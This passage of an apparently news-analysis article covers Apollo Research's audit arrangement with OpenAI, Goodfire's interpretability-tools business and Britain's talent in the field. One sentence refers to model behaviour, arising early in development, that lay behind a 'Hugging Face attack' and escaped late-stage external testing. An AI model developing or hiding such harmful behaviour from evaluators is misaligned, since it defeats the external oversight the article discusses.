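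Apollo's deal is closer to an audit than Goodfire's. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack because that behaviour arose much earlier. A seller of interpretability tools would have had the same difficulty.

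Demand for these tools has so far come mostly from scientists with large models and from companies that want their own models to work better. Safety concerns seem to have brought OpenAI to Goodfire, but only after a public disaster, and the agreed work includes a good deal of ordinary debugging. Goodfire also plans special prices and grants for safety researchers, which suggests that it doesn't expect many of them to pay $1,000 a month. None of the partners named in its February announcement was a government body.

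Britain has people with the right skills. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, the London AI lab, before co-founding the company. Rumbelow had been an alignment researcher at Aligned AI, an Oxford company, according to her profile on The Org. Britain also had a largely British customer in Prima Mente, which has staff in London, trained its classifier on blood from an Oxford study and is testing its model at British sites. But Prima Mente turned to Goodfire, in San Francisco, to find out what the model had learned. Leap had no suitable product, because leap-ie worked only on image classifiers and Disco trains its own models.
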